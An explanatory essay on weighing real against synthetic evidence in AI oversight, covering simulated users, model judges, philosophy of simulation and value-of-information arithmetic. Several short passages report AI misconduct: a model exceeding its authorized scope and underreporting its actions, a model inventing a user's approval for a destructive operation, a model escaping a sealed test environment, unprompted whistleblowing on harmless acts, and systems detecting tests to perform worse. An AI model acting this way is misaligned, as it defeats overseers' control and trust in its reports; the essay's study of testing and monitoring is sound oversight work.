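# When Real-World Evidence Is Worth More Than Synthetic Data in AI Oversight

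## Oversight decisions and the evidence they rest on

AI oversight means finding out how an AI system behaves and using that knowledge to decide who may use it and on what terms. Developers do most of this work before they release a model, and outside testers and governments do some of it too. They can gather evidence by observing the system with real people and real tasks, which is slow and expensive, or by having AI models invent the people, the tasks or both, which is cheap enough to repeat a million times. Statisticians have long had to choose between a small good sample and a large doubtful one, and most of their tools for making that choice also apply here.

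On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had been due in ChatGPT the following month and had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model kept to the scope its user had authorized, and the other tested whether it reported the actions it had taken.

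An oversight decision is a choice about an AI system that evidence could change, such as whether to restrict a model, add a safeguard or withdraw a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made several at once in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), everyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organizations could use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

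Suppose a team facing such a choice has a fixed budget and a launch date. It can run a million generated test conversations overnight, or pay for a study with real people that takes weeks. Whether the generated conversations are the better choice depends on where they are inaccurate, which in turn depends on which parts of them are synthetic.

### Which parts are real

Real-world evidence means observations of the actual system with actual users, experts or deployment conditions. Synthetic evidence means observations in which a model or simulator supplies the inputs, the user, the environment or the rating. The two definitions overlap because most tests are real in some parts and generated in others, so it helps to consider the four parts separately. The input is whatever starts the exchange, such as a question or a task. The user is whoever responds to the system during the exchange. The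 environment is everything the system acts on or through, such as files, websites, tools and the software around it. The rating is the judgment of what the system did.

| Kind of evidence | Input | User | Environment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge scoring real chats | Real | Real | Real | Generated |
| Simulated customer | Written or generated | Generated | Usually simulated | Usually automatic |
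| Invented agent scenario | Sketched by a person, filled in by a model | Generated | Generated | Generated |
| Replayed conversation | Real | Real up to the new reply, then absent | Real or simulated tools | Usually automatic |
| Trial with human participants | Usually set by researchers | Real | Real or built for the trial | Participants, experts or a program |

A model judge is a language model that rates outputs in place of a human. In the simplest case, it reads finished chats between real people and the system. Anthropic does something similar with its model's traffic inside the company, using an automated pipeline to screen real work and some test transcripts. The pipeline detected the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model quoted the user as saying something they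 had never written. The user, the task and the computer system in that case were all real. The remaining concern is how much the screening missed.

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person talking to the system under test, such as a customer who wants to change a booking. Such a simulator can fill two of the four parts, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. A behavioral gap occurs when the simulated customer acts differently from a human one, for example in how it reacts to the agent's mistakes. An evaluative gap occurs when the automatic verdict differs from a real customer's, either on whether the agent completed the task or on how good the service felt. Bringing in real customers closes only the behavioral gap if the team keeps the automatic verdict.

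Nearly everything in an invented agent scenario is generated. Petri, a tool Anthropic built to run such scenarios, starts from a researcher's short instruction. An auditor model simulates the users, invents the tools and writes their results, adjusting to what the model under study does. A judge model then scores the transcript. In one set of tests, the model under study was an agent with a routine task in a fictional organization, and the organization's files contained signs of wrongdoing that were hard to reach.

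To replay a conversation, a developer takes a real past chat, deletes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces this method as deployment simulation. The person in the chat is real but cannot respond to the new answer, as a participant in a human trial could. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a trial in which people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria interacted with AI agents, as a check on the simulated users that usually take their place. Even in trials, researchers often assign the tasks, and participants have less at stake in an assigned task than customers have in their own.

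Overseers can also replace the synthetic parts of a test with real ones, one at a time. Anthropic describes an add-on to Petri called Dish, which runs invented scenarios with the standing instructions and surrounding software the model has in actual use. This makes much of the environment real but doesn't change the user or the rating.

The real parts of a body of evidence can be unrepresentative or out of date. In making its case for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI cited the model's safer answers to challenging requests drawn from production and to attacks by human testers. Real people wrote those requests, but a set picked for difficulty gives a failure rate for difficult requests, not for ordinary use. Fresh evidence is real-world evidence recent enough that the system, its users and their tasks have changed little since. A log of last year's chats is real, but the responses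 in it came from last year's model. Anthropic starts some of its invented scenarios from real internal sessions, but does so sparingly, partly because a transcript that one model produced is an unnatural starting point for a newer one.

### Bias, variance and blind spots

Suppose a shop wants to release a service agent but will hold it back if tests show it mishandling more than 3% of refund requests. The true rate with real customers is 4%, which nobody knows yet. With simulated customers, the rate is only 2% because they are easier to serve. A gap in that direction is plausible. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for AI agents, cites a comparison in which many simulated users were excessively polite and forgiving.

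The shop's estimate can be off for two reasons. Chance decides which conversations land in the sample, so a repeat of the same test gives a slightly different figure. Variance measures that scatter, as the average squared distance between the estimate and its own long-run average. For a failure rate p and n independent conversations it equals p(1 − p)/n, so it shrinks as n grows. Bias is the part of the error that stays when the shop collects more data of the same kind. Here it is 2% minus 4%, or −2 percentage points, whatever n may be. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, combines them:

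mean squared error = bias² + variance

The table below gives square roots, so that the errors are in percentage points.

| Test | Bias | Chance error (root of variance) | Typical error (root of mean squared error) | How often the shop wrongly releases the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated conversations | −2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 86% of the time |
| 10,000 simulated conversations | −2 | 0.14 | 2.0 | Practically always |
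| 1,000,000 simulated conversations | −2 | 0.014 | 2.0 | Practically always |
| 400 real conversations | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19% of the time |

Going from a hundred simulated conversations to a million cuts the chance error a hundredfold and the typical error by less than a fifth. It also makes the decision worse. With a hundred, the shop stumbles on the right choice about one time in seven, by luck. With a million it never does, and the tiny error bars make the wrong answer look certain. The 400 real conversations leave a fair amount of doubt, and they are still far better. (The zero in their row holds only if those 400 customers resemble the ones who will come later.)

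The same arithmetic applies when only the rating is generated. A model judge gives the same answer different scores on different tries, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows how to spread repeated queries so that the average scores come as close as possible to the true ones. The method handles this scatter well, but it assumes that the judge's noise has a mean of zero, meaning that the judge has no bias. If a judge overrates long answers by half a point on average, averaging a thousand queries will not remove that error.

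Bias does less harm when the decision depends on a comparison. If a test understates the failure rates of an old and a new model by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. Anthropic treats the scores from its own behavioral audit as useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios were included. The finding that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor is also a comparison, and it could hold even if neither model's score matched what users would have encountered. Bias can still lead to the wrong decision when a result is checked against a fixed limit like the shop's 3%, or when the bias differs between the two models, for example because the newer one is better at noticing that it is being tested.

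A blind spot is a class of failures that a given test cannot reveal, however often anyone runs it. Anthropic encountered one when it tested whether its new model could manipulate people at scale. The company had a version of the model with reduced safety training run multi-week influence campaigns on simulated social media platforms with account bans and rate limits. One campaign aimed to depress turnout for a candidate, the other to inflame social divisions. The model ran each campaign eight times at each of three difficulty levels, and its median scores at the hardest level were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Those scores are in the range for the higher of Anthropic's two risk tiers, which describes a model that can run such an operation from end to end with less than 10% human oversight.

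Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum the simulation could measure that they no longer separated models near the threshold. The tier's definition also depends partly on experiences that only a person can have, such as coming to trust the model or keeping a changed belief afterward. The simulation's targets were other copies of Claude, so running it eight thousand times instead of eight would not have measured those experiences.

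Not every gap in a test is a blind spot in this strict sense. Anthropic lists very long sessions and languages other than English among the gaps in its audit, but coverage there is merely thin, and more scenarios would help. The audit's treatment of groups of AI agents is closer to a blind spot, since a single investigator model plays all the other agents and may not reproduce what real groups do. With either kind of gap, a clean result provides little evidence about the cases the test leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges in a later revision that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

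### Why overseers use synthetic evidence

The most obvious reason to use model judgments instead of human ones is price. Saha and colleagues estimate that a human judgment costs $5 and a model's costs a cent or less. Judging 10,000 answers would therefore cost $50,000 with humans and at most $100 with a model, and a developer pays that again each time they adjust the model being tested and recheck it.

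Speed matters about as much. To test a hypothesis about a model's behavior by hand, researchers have to build an environment, run the model in it, read the transcripts and add up the results. Anthropic says this takes minutes of hands-on effort with Petri, which the company first demonstrated on 14 models with 111 written instructions. Anthropic also describes a companion tool, Bloom, that generates many scenarios to measure how often a single behavior occurs. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a six-week study may produce sound results about a version that no longer exists.

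Ordinary use seldom contains some of the cases that overseers most need to know about. Anthropic's audit ran about 4,100 sessions from some 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Among other things, it checked whether the model would help with nerve agents, radiological weapons or planning a coup. Anthropic acknowledges that these scenarios do not follow the pattern of real use, a deliberate choice that lets it target the situations it considers most informative or dangerous. A sample of real traffic would contain almost no requests of this kind, and overseers who relied on it would have to wait for people to make them.

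Invented scenarios also allow controlled experiments, because researchers can change one detail of a story at a time, which they cannot do with real corporate scandals. Anthropic did this with Petri to study when models report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The models did so less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the organization's leaders were not complicit. Some tried to report supposed offenses that were harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

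Privacy restricts the use of real data more than invented data. OpenAI replayed only chats from users who let the company use their data to improve models, and it removed identifying details first. Outside auditors normally cannot see such chats. By contrast, anyone can download Petri, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in its testing.

Finally, a simulation can reveal harmful failures without exposing the public to them. A realistic trial of the influence campaigns would have meant trying to discourage real people from voting. The same concern applies to agents that use tools. When OpenAI replays an agent's past work with a new model, a second model simulates the tools, because repeating the work with live access would be difficult and possibly dangerous. How well a simulation protects people depends on how well the test environment is isolated. While one of Anthropic's partners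 was evaluating Fable 5.1, the model found a flaw in the partner's sealed test environment in one of thousands of trials and read files outside it.

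## Whether observing the real system is better than simulating it

The advantages of synthetic evidence described so far are practical. It is cheap, quick, private and safe. A team could accept all of this and still consider it inferior, to be used only when real evidence is unavailable. Philosophers of science have argued for more than two decades about whether computer simulations are inferior to experiments in this way. Their examples come mostly from physics, biology and economics, but the arguments apply to simulated customers too.

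Both sides distinguish the object, which the investigator works on, from the target, which the investigator wants to learn about. Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, imagines two physicists who study jets of gas near black holes. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid, and the other runs a program based on the theory of fluids. Neither studies a gas jet directly, so each needs an argument that the object behaves like the target in the ways that matter. Philosophers call this the problem of external validity. It also arises for the shop's 400 real conversations.

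### The argument from shared material

According to Winsberg, the philosopher Francesco Guala proposed in 2002 that experiments and simulations differ in how the object studied resembles the target. In an experiment, the two are deeply similar materially and the same material causes act in both, whereas in a simulation the similarity is only abstract and formal.

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, concluded from this that experiments are stronger evidence than models. People trading in an economist's laboratory are the same kind of thing as people trading in a market, while a model of the market consists of mathematics. Morgan argues that because an experiment and the world share "the same stuff", we are more justified in reasoning from the experiment to the world.

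Guala also suggested a reason why sharing material should help, which he called blackboxing. An experimenter can expect a piece of gold to behave like other gold without knowing why gold behaves as it does. Someone simulating gold has to specify a mechanism, and any detail of it may be wrong.

Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, replied that the similarity has to be relevant to the question but need not be material. A physical model of the weather could be made of the same material as the real atmosphere and still be a worse guide than a computer simulation.

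Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, discusses twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that Richard Lenski's laboratory founded from a single cell in 1988 and left to evolve. In three of them, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold in 10,000 generations, and the researchers inferred that the same mechanism might raise mutation rates in wild *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Cell size also increased in sudden steps, and the researchers suggested that rare helpful mutations might explain similar bursts of change in the fossil record. The close kinship between the laboratory and wild bacteria supports the first inference but not the second, which depends on whether the fossil populations lived in constant environments and seldom had helpful mutations. Both inferences draw on the same laboratory populations, so knowing what the studied object is made of isn't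 enough to judge how good the evidence is.

### What the investigator already knows

Winsberg thinks the distinction between formal and material similarity is confused. Engineers simulate silicon devices on silicon chips, but the shared silicon is irrelevant because the program would run equally well on gallium arsenide. He thinks experiments and simulations differ in the background knowledge investigators use to justify drawing conclusions about the target from the object they study. The physicist with the tank argues that the tank and the gas jet are the same kind of system in the relevant respects. The programmer claims to have reliable principles for building models of the target, including the theory of fluids, physical intuition about which simplifications are safe, and computing methods that have worked before.

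Neither argument is stronger in general. Winsberg holds that a study's reliability depends on how good the background knowledge is and how skillfully the investigator uses it. He grants that experiments come first in one sense, since nobody would trust principles for building models without testing them against experiments and observations.

This standard is hard to meet for simulated customers, because no theory of customers is nearly as good as the theory of fluids. A developer has to rely on the language model's training on a large amount of human writing, and on any comparisons that have been made with real customers. That may be enough for some questions, but the developer has to show that it is.

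### Roush's argument, premise by premise

Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, agrees that shared material is not what matters and defends the superiority of experiment anyway. The claim concerns a single definite question about the actual world. It also assumes that the experimenter and the simulator have the same background knowledge, equal skill and whatever tools they need. Using simulations to explore possibilities or to plan experiments falls outside it. The argument can be set out like this:

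1. The answer depends partly on a feature of the world that neither investigator knows, and that nobody needs to know in order to read the result as an answer.
2. The feature is present in the experimenter's sample and affects the result without anyone having to describe it.
3. The simulator has to put something in its place, or the program produces no result.
4. Knowing no more than the experimenter, the simulator can only guess, and the result then depends on the guess.
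5. The sample and the target belong to a kind whose members share the unknown feature.
6. The experiment therefore gives a better-justified answer.

Roush develops this from the experiments in which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at very thin gold foil and found that some bounced back. Nobody then knew how positive charge was distributed inside an atom, but the gold deflected the particles anyway. A programmer simulating the experiment with the knowledge of 1910 would have had to assume a distribution, and would have learned only what followed from it. A correct simulation needed knowledge that came later, which is why Roush describes simulation as always "one step behind".

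The first premise is false wherever people already know enough. Chemists can calculate how swapping one atom for another will change the angles of the bonds in DNA's backbone, and Parke sees nothing to gain from doing an experiment to answer that question. Roush accepts cases like this, but points out that people can know enough without knowing that they do. An experiment can provide an independent check. In oversight, an invented invoice is usually enough to test whether a refund agent adds up invoices correctly, since nothing unknown about customers affects the sum.

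The second premise requires the experiment to let the unknown feature act undisturbed. A stray magnetic field near the foil could bend the particles back toward their original path and hide the effect. Roush assumes that both investigators are skilled enough to check for such a field. That assumption is fair in an argument about principle, but real studies are often badly run, and when they are, this premise is one of the first to fail.

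The third premise fits a hand-written program better than a language model. When a language model simulates a customer, nobody writes rules for how that customer gets confused or annoyed. The model learns such patterns from human writing, and may learn some that its developers could not have listed. On Roush's terms, that writing is extra background knowledge, so simulation and observation are no longer being compared with the same background knowledge. The argument still holds, but only for what the writing leaves out, such as how people react to a new agent that behaves unlike anything they have dealt with before.

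People who run simulations can also do better than the fourth premise suggests, because they can test their guesses indirectly. Experiments cannot yet follow a fast-folding protein atom by atom, so researchers assume a field of forces, run the simulation, and compare its output with things they can measure, such as the rate of folding and the final shape. If enough of these match, they infer that the assumed forces are roughly right and trust the simulated stages in between. *Simulation and Calibration* (2021) argues that calibrating a simulation, which means adjusting its uncertain parameters, produces a different kind of evidence from running it uncalibrated, and that comparisons with experiments should take this into account. Roush allows that a protein simulation could in the limit deserve as much trust as an experiment, but only because experiments would have validated it in every respect.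 A team that wants to trust a simulated customer that much therefore has to observe some real customers.

The fifth premise is the hardest to satisfy with people. Human livers do not all respond to a drug in the same way, so the investigator has to define a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55. With gold, almost any sample will do, because the atoms are nearly identical. The kind can also be man-made. All tires of one model come from the same process, so buyers can road-test a few to learn about the rest, even if the rubber recipe is secret.

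An AI model is like the tire in this respect. Copies of one version share the same learned numbers, so a test of one copy applies to the others under the same conditions, even though nobody can fully explain the model's behavior from those numbers. The model's users are more like the drug patients, because a study of one group may not apply to another.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion covers only comparisons where the simulation and the real observations are otherwise equal, and Roush says scientists seldom face one. The shop doesn't face one either, since it is weighing a million simulated conversations against 400 real ones. The argument doesn't establish how many simulated conversations are worth one real one. It does explain how a simulation can be biased, since all million conversations leave out the same unknown cause.

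### Surprise and confounding

Morgan's second argument concerns what each method can discover. A model can surprise its builder, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of assumptions in advance. But the builder chose those assumptions and can in principle trace the result back to them. An experiment can also confound, by which Morgan means produce a result that existing theory cannot explain.

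Morgan's example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Participants played buyers and sellers. Each had a card with a price limit taken from a model of supply and demand, and they were free to bargain within it. The average price was lower than the theory predicted, and the number of sales was higher. Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend toward equilibrium. He could learn this only because the rules let participants behave differently from the model. Morgan warns against "over-taming" participants, or constraining them so tightly that they can only act out the theory.

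Parke answers that simulations also produce plenty of unexpected behavior. In one study, researchers used Avida, a program in which small self-copying programs compete and evolve. They wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed the mutants that did better. The population kept adapting because its members had evolved to detect the test environment and perform worse there.

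Parke separates unexpected behavior from hidden mechanisms, which were in the object all along. Barbara McClintock found one when her work on maize revealed that genes can move along a chromosome. Simulations can contain hidden mechanisms of a sort, such as simple rules that turn out to generate familiar patterns in a whole population. But Parke concedes that physical systems are arguably much better places to find mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals. French and Murphy (2023), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, further challenge Morgan's distinction by extending the discussion to thought experiments and theoretical derivations.

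Morgan's claim seems too strong as she states it, since people who build large simulations often can't trace a result to its source. A narrower version is consistent with Parke's examples. A simulation can reveal unforeseen effects, but only of the causes it contains. Which causes are missing depends on which parts of the test are real. When a refund agent talks to a simulated customer, the agent is the actual system and may do something nobody can explain. If the simulated customer does something strange, the team has learned about the simulator but perhaps nothing about customers.

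### Planets and customers

Winsberg's best example against the view that experiments are generally better than simulations is the solar system. He argues that a careful simulation that calculates orbits from Newton's laws tells us more about the planets than almost any experiment he can imagine. An alternative experiment might use steel balls circling on a stretched rubber sheet. The balls are real matter and gravity really pulls on them, but their shared material with the planets doesn't help, because friction slows them down and the sheet gives the wrong relation between distance and force. The balls have no advantage under Roush's argument either, because the main causes of planetary motion are known and the balls are not the same kind of system as the planets in the respects that matter.

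Observing the planets is different from observing steel balls. Astronomers found by watching Mercury that its orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's laws predict. A simulation built only from those laws could not have shown this. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. The Newtonian simulation had been excellent for most purposes, but it lacked a cause that nobody had known to include.

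The refund agent is a harder case. The shop could test it with a simulated customer or with a paid participant who pretends their parcel arrived broken. Morgan's argument from shared material favors the participant because they are human, but whether that helps depends on what the shop wants to know.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether customers misread the agent's message about the return deadline. Participants chosen to resemble those customers will probably misread it for the same reasons, even if nobody can say why. A language model may understand the message perfectly. Roush's conditions seem nearly met, so human participants are the better choice here.

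Now suppose the shop wants to know how many customers give up after the agent wrongly refuses them. The participant has lost no money, gets paid either way and may have instructions to ask twice. The participant therefore lacks the main reason real customers persist, which is wanting their own money back. Being human does not supply that reason, so the fifth premise fails. A simulated customer adjusted to match thousands of real complaints might well come closer to the real rate. Chamberlin's participants also played roles, but he was studying bargaining, and their roles left them free to bargain.

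The simulated customer's lack of a body does not in itself count against it. Roush imagines aliens made of some other material who live among humans and never behave outside the human range. Behavioral studies that happened to include them would still hold for humans. Similarly, findings from simulated customers would hold for real ones if the simulated customers behaved like them in every way relevant to the question. The simulated customers described earlier don't meet this condition because they are too polite and forgiving.

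### Causes nobody thought to include

Real-world evidence is therefore not automatically better than simulation. Its advantage is that it can contain causes nobody thought to simulate. To get that advantage, an overseer has to check whether a factor missing from the simulator could change the answer, and whether that factor would be present and able to have an effect in the real study. Such a factor is hard to rule out when a system is new or its users are unfamiliar, but studies with assigned tasks and scripted roles often exclude it or keep it from having an effect.

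This advantage does not require an experiment. Boyd and Matthiessen argue in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology* that experiments are not generally superior to observation, and that the benefits credited to them do not come from physical manipulation as such. A record of ordinary use, in which nobody intervened, can therefore be good evidence. Developers sometimes find failures in real traffic that no one had written a test for.

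Roush argues that destroying the last known stocks of the smallpox virus would lower one risk, but would also make it impossible to answer questions about the virus that nobody can yet formulate and no simulation could settle. Similar reasoning applies to a shop, though the stakes are much smaller. If it replaces all its real testing with simulated customers, it loses its chance of noticing what the simulator leaves out.

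## What a piece of evidence is worth to a decision

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a piece of evidence before choosing. A real study can pick up causes that a simulator leaves out, but if a team would release its model whatever the study found, the study would not improve that decision and may not be worth buying. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate the value of information in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed the idea in a 1966 paper called *Information Value Theory*. *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) explains it as the highest price a rational decision maker should pay for a set of data. The decision maker can then compare that price with the cost of collecting the data.

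### A model that may be bad

Suppose a team has finished a model, which is bad if it has a serious fault that will do harm after release and good otherwise. On a common scale, such as millions of dollars, releasing a good model is worth +10 and releasing a bad one is worth −100. Holding back either kind is worth 0. Based on earlier models, the team estimates an 8% chance that this one is bad.

With no further evidence, releasing the model is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 on average. That is slightly better than 0, so the team should release it. The break-even point is a 1 in 11 chance (about 9.1%) that the model is bad, because one bad release cancels the gains from ten good ones.

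Now give the team an infallible test. In 92% of cases it finds that the model is good and the team gains 10. In the other 8% the team holds back and loses nothing. The average is 9.2, which is 8.0 more than the team could expect without the test. This difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = E[max over a of U(a, θ)] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown state of the world (good or bad), a is the action, U is the payoff, and E is the average over the team's current beliefs. On the left the team learns θ before picking an action, while on the right it must pick a single action without knowing θ. No study of whether this model is bad, however large or realistic, can be worth more than 8.0.

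Actual tests make mistakes. Suppose a trial with real users detects 90% of bad models and correctly passes 90% of good ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Good models | Bad models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the trial | 828 | 8 |
| Fail the trial | 92 | 72 |

About 1% of the models that pass the trial are bad, compared with 44% of those that fail, so the team should release a model only if it passes. The average payoff is then 7.48, which is 6.28 more than without the trial. A quicker calculation gives the same figure. The team would have released the model anyway, so the trial changes the decision only when the model fails. Over 1,000 models, it prevents 72 bad releases, which avoids a loss of 7,200, and blocks 92 good ones, which gives up a gain of 920. The difference is 6,280, or 6.28 per model.

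The general formula is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), where y is the result of the test:

EVSI = E over y of [max over a of E[U(a, θ) | y]] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)]

A synthetic test that also passes 90% of good models but detects only 50% of bad ones prevents 40 bad releases instead of 72. It is worth 4,000 − 920 = 3,080 per thousand models, or 3.08 each. The real trial is worth 3.20 more per model, so the team should pay at most that much extra for it, including the cost of any delay.

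Repeating the synthetic test many times might not close this gap. If it misses half of the bad models because of a blind spot, repetition can at best eliminate the false alarms. The test would then prevent 40 bad releases and block no good ones, for a value of 4.0. A single real trial is still worth over 50% more, even with its false alarms.

The values of two tests can't simply be added together either. If the two tests make their errors independently, a model that passed the real trial and then fails the synthetic test has a 4.6% chance of being bad, up from 1%, which is still low enough to release it. A model that failed the trial and then passes the synthetic test has a 30% chance of being bad, down from 44%, which is still far too high. The synthetic test is worth 3.08 by itself, but it is worth nothing to a team that already has the trial result, because it can't change the decision.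 Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, lists several plausible rules about the value of information that are false in general, including the rule that it adds up across independent sources of uncertainty.

### Bits that change nothing

People who design experiments often aim at something else. In 1956 Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much information it provides, using the measure that Claude Shannon had developed for communication. That measure starts from entropy, which describes how uncertain someone is about a question. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a question whose answer is nearly certain has much less. The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the average drop in entropy it brings:

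EIG = H(θ) − E over y of [H(θ | y)] = E[log₂ (p(y | θ) / p(y))]

H(θ) is the entropy before the experiment, and H(θ | y) is the entropy after seeing result y. In the last expression, p(y | θ) is the probability of the result if θ is true, and p(y) is its overall probability. This quantity has become a standard target in Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics in which experimenters choose experiments by averaging over their beliefs. The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) focuses on methods of this kind.

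Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An overseer does have a decision to reach, and evidence that carries more information can be worth less to that decision, or even nothing. Suppose a model has failed its trial and the team knows that one of two equally likely faults is responsible. A log file that identifies the fault carries one bit of information. If the team will hold the model back in either case, the log is worth nothing to the release decision. It may be worth a lot to the engineers who have to repair the model, since they have a different decision to make. The infallible test described above carries only 0.40 bits, because the team was already fairly sure that the model was good, but it is worth 8.0.

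The two targets can also disagree about which of two useful tests is better. This table adds a strict test and a lenient one to the earlier example:

| Test | Bad models detected | Good models passed | Information gain (bits) | Value to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible test | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 8.00 |
| Real trial | 90% | 90% | 0.17 | 6.28 |
| Strict test | 90% | 60% | 0.06 | 3.52 |
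| Lenient test | 40% | 99% | 0.10 | 3.11 |
| Synthetic test | 50% | 90% | 0.05 | 3.08 |

The lenient test provides more information than the strict one but is worth less to the decision because it misses more bad models. Missing a bad model does ten times as much harm as holding back a good one, and information gain doesn't measure that difference.

Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, show something similar for experiments that measure several unknown quantities at once. If the decision depends on only some of those quantities, then under their assumptions, reducing uncertainty about the others increases the information gain but doesn't change the decision. When they designed experiments for the decision instead, on problems such as controlling an epidemic and setting a drug dose, they found that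 a wider range of experiments was nearly optimal than information gain had suggested. Someone with a small budget may therefore be able to choose a cheaper design and lose very little.

Information gain is still a reasonable target when nobody knows yet what decisions the data will serve. It is the value of information for one particular task, which is to report a probability for each possible answer and receive a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Some comparisons don't depend on the task. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision if adding noise to its results can imitate the other's. The real trial is better than the synthetic test in this sense, because randomly turning 45% of the trial's failures into passes and 5% of its passes into failures gives exactly the synthetic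 test's error rates. The synthetic test therefore can't be more valuable than the trial, whatever the stakes, although it could still be the better purchase because of its price. Neither the strict test nor the lenient one is better for every decision, so a team choosing between them has to consider the stakes.

### Good's theorem

In both formulas, the value of information can be zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, showing that free evidence cannot lower expected utility and raises it if some possible result would change the choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found an earlier version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

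To prove this, suppose that without the evidence the best action is to release. A team that looks at the evidence first can still release whatever the result, and would then do exactly as well as before. But it can also choose the best action for each result, which is at least as good as releasing. Averaged over the results, looking first therefore does at least as well as releasing without looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the team to a government that can set one tax policy for a whole country or a separate one for each state. If it picks the best policy for each state, the national total can't be lower than under a single policy.

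The theorem depends on several premises:

1. The evidence costs nothing, and that includes time and lost opportunities.
2. Gathering it does not change the facts that matter or the available actions.
3. The decision maker will update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, will then choose the action with the highest expected utility, and knows this in advance.
4. The evidence settles a definite question, so that the decision maker learns which one of several non-overlapping answers is true.
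5. The decision maker values an action by its expected payoff across the possible states of the world, and does not treat their own choice as evidence about which state is actual.

Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film to show how the second premise can fail. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. In oversight, a trial with real users can break this premise if it exposes the model to people who then learn how to misuse it. Generated conversations inside a sealed environment are less likely to break the premise.

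Ahmed and Salow argue against the fourth premise with the example of an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, they learn that it points at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. So whether the true position is odd or even, a glance supports the wrong answer. Suppose they can bet on odd or even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Neither bet is worth buying before they look, but after looking they will buy the one that loses. They can work this out beforehand, so they should refuse to look, even though looking is free. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, which would rule the case out.

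According to Wheeler, a common defense of the theorem is that apparent exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. That explains the match well enough, but it doesn't cover cases where a team is wrong about how good its evidence is.

### Trusting a test too much

Unlike the person with the clock, a team that overrates its test can't foresee the problem. Suppose the team's next model is riskier, with a 15% chance of being bad. Releasing it would be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the team should hold it back, which is worth 0. Someone then offers the team a free synthetic test. The team believes the test detects 90% of bad models and passes 90% of good ones. The figure for good models is right, but the test detects only 20% of bad ones, perhaps because its simulated users rarely trigger the fault.

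| Out of 1,000 such models | What the team believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Good models that pass | 765 | 765 |
| Bad models that pass | 15 | 120 |
| Chance that a model that passes is bad | 1.9% | 13.6% |
| Average payoff from releasing only after a pass | +6.15 | −4.35 |

The team believes the left-hand column, so it releases the model after every pass. It loses 4.35 on average, but would have lost nothing without the test. The test was free and every pass was genuine, so the loss comes entirely from the team's mistaken belief about the detection rate. If the team had known the true rate, it would have held the model back even after a pass, and the test would have been worth exactly 0.

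This doesn't refute Good's theorem. Ahmed and Salow point out that the theorem guarantees an improvement only in expectation, based on the beliefs someone has before they look. In their example, a gambler listens to a tip about a horse race. The tipster doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the gambler has some opinion of how reliable the tipster is and the gambler's expectations follow from it. The team was right to expect a gain of 6.15, given its own beliefs. But an overseer cares about what will happen to users, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that users can expect to benefit if the beliefs about the test are wrong.

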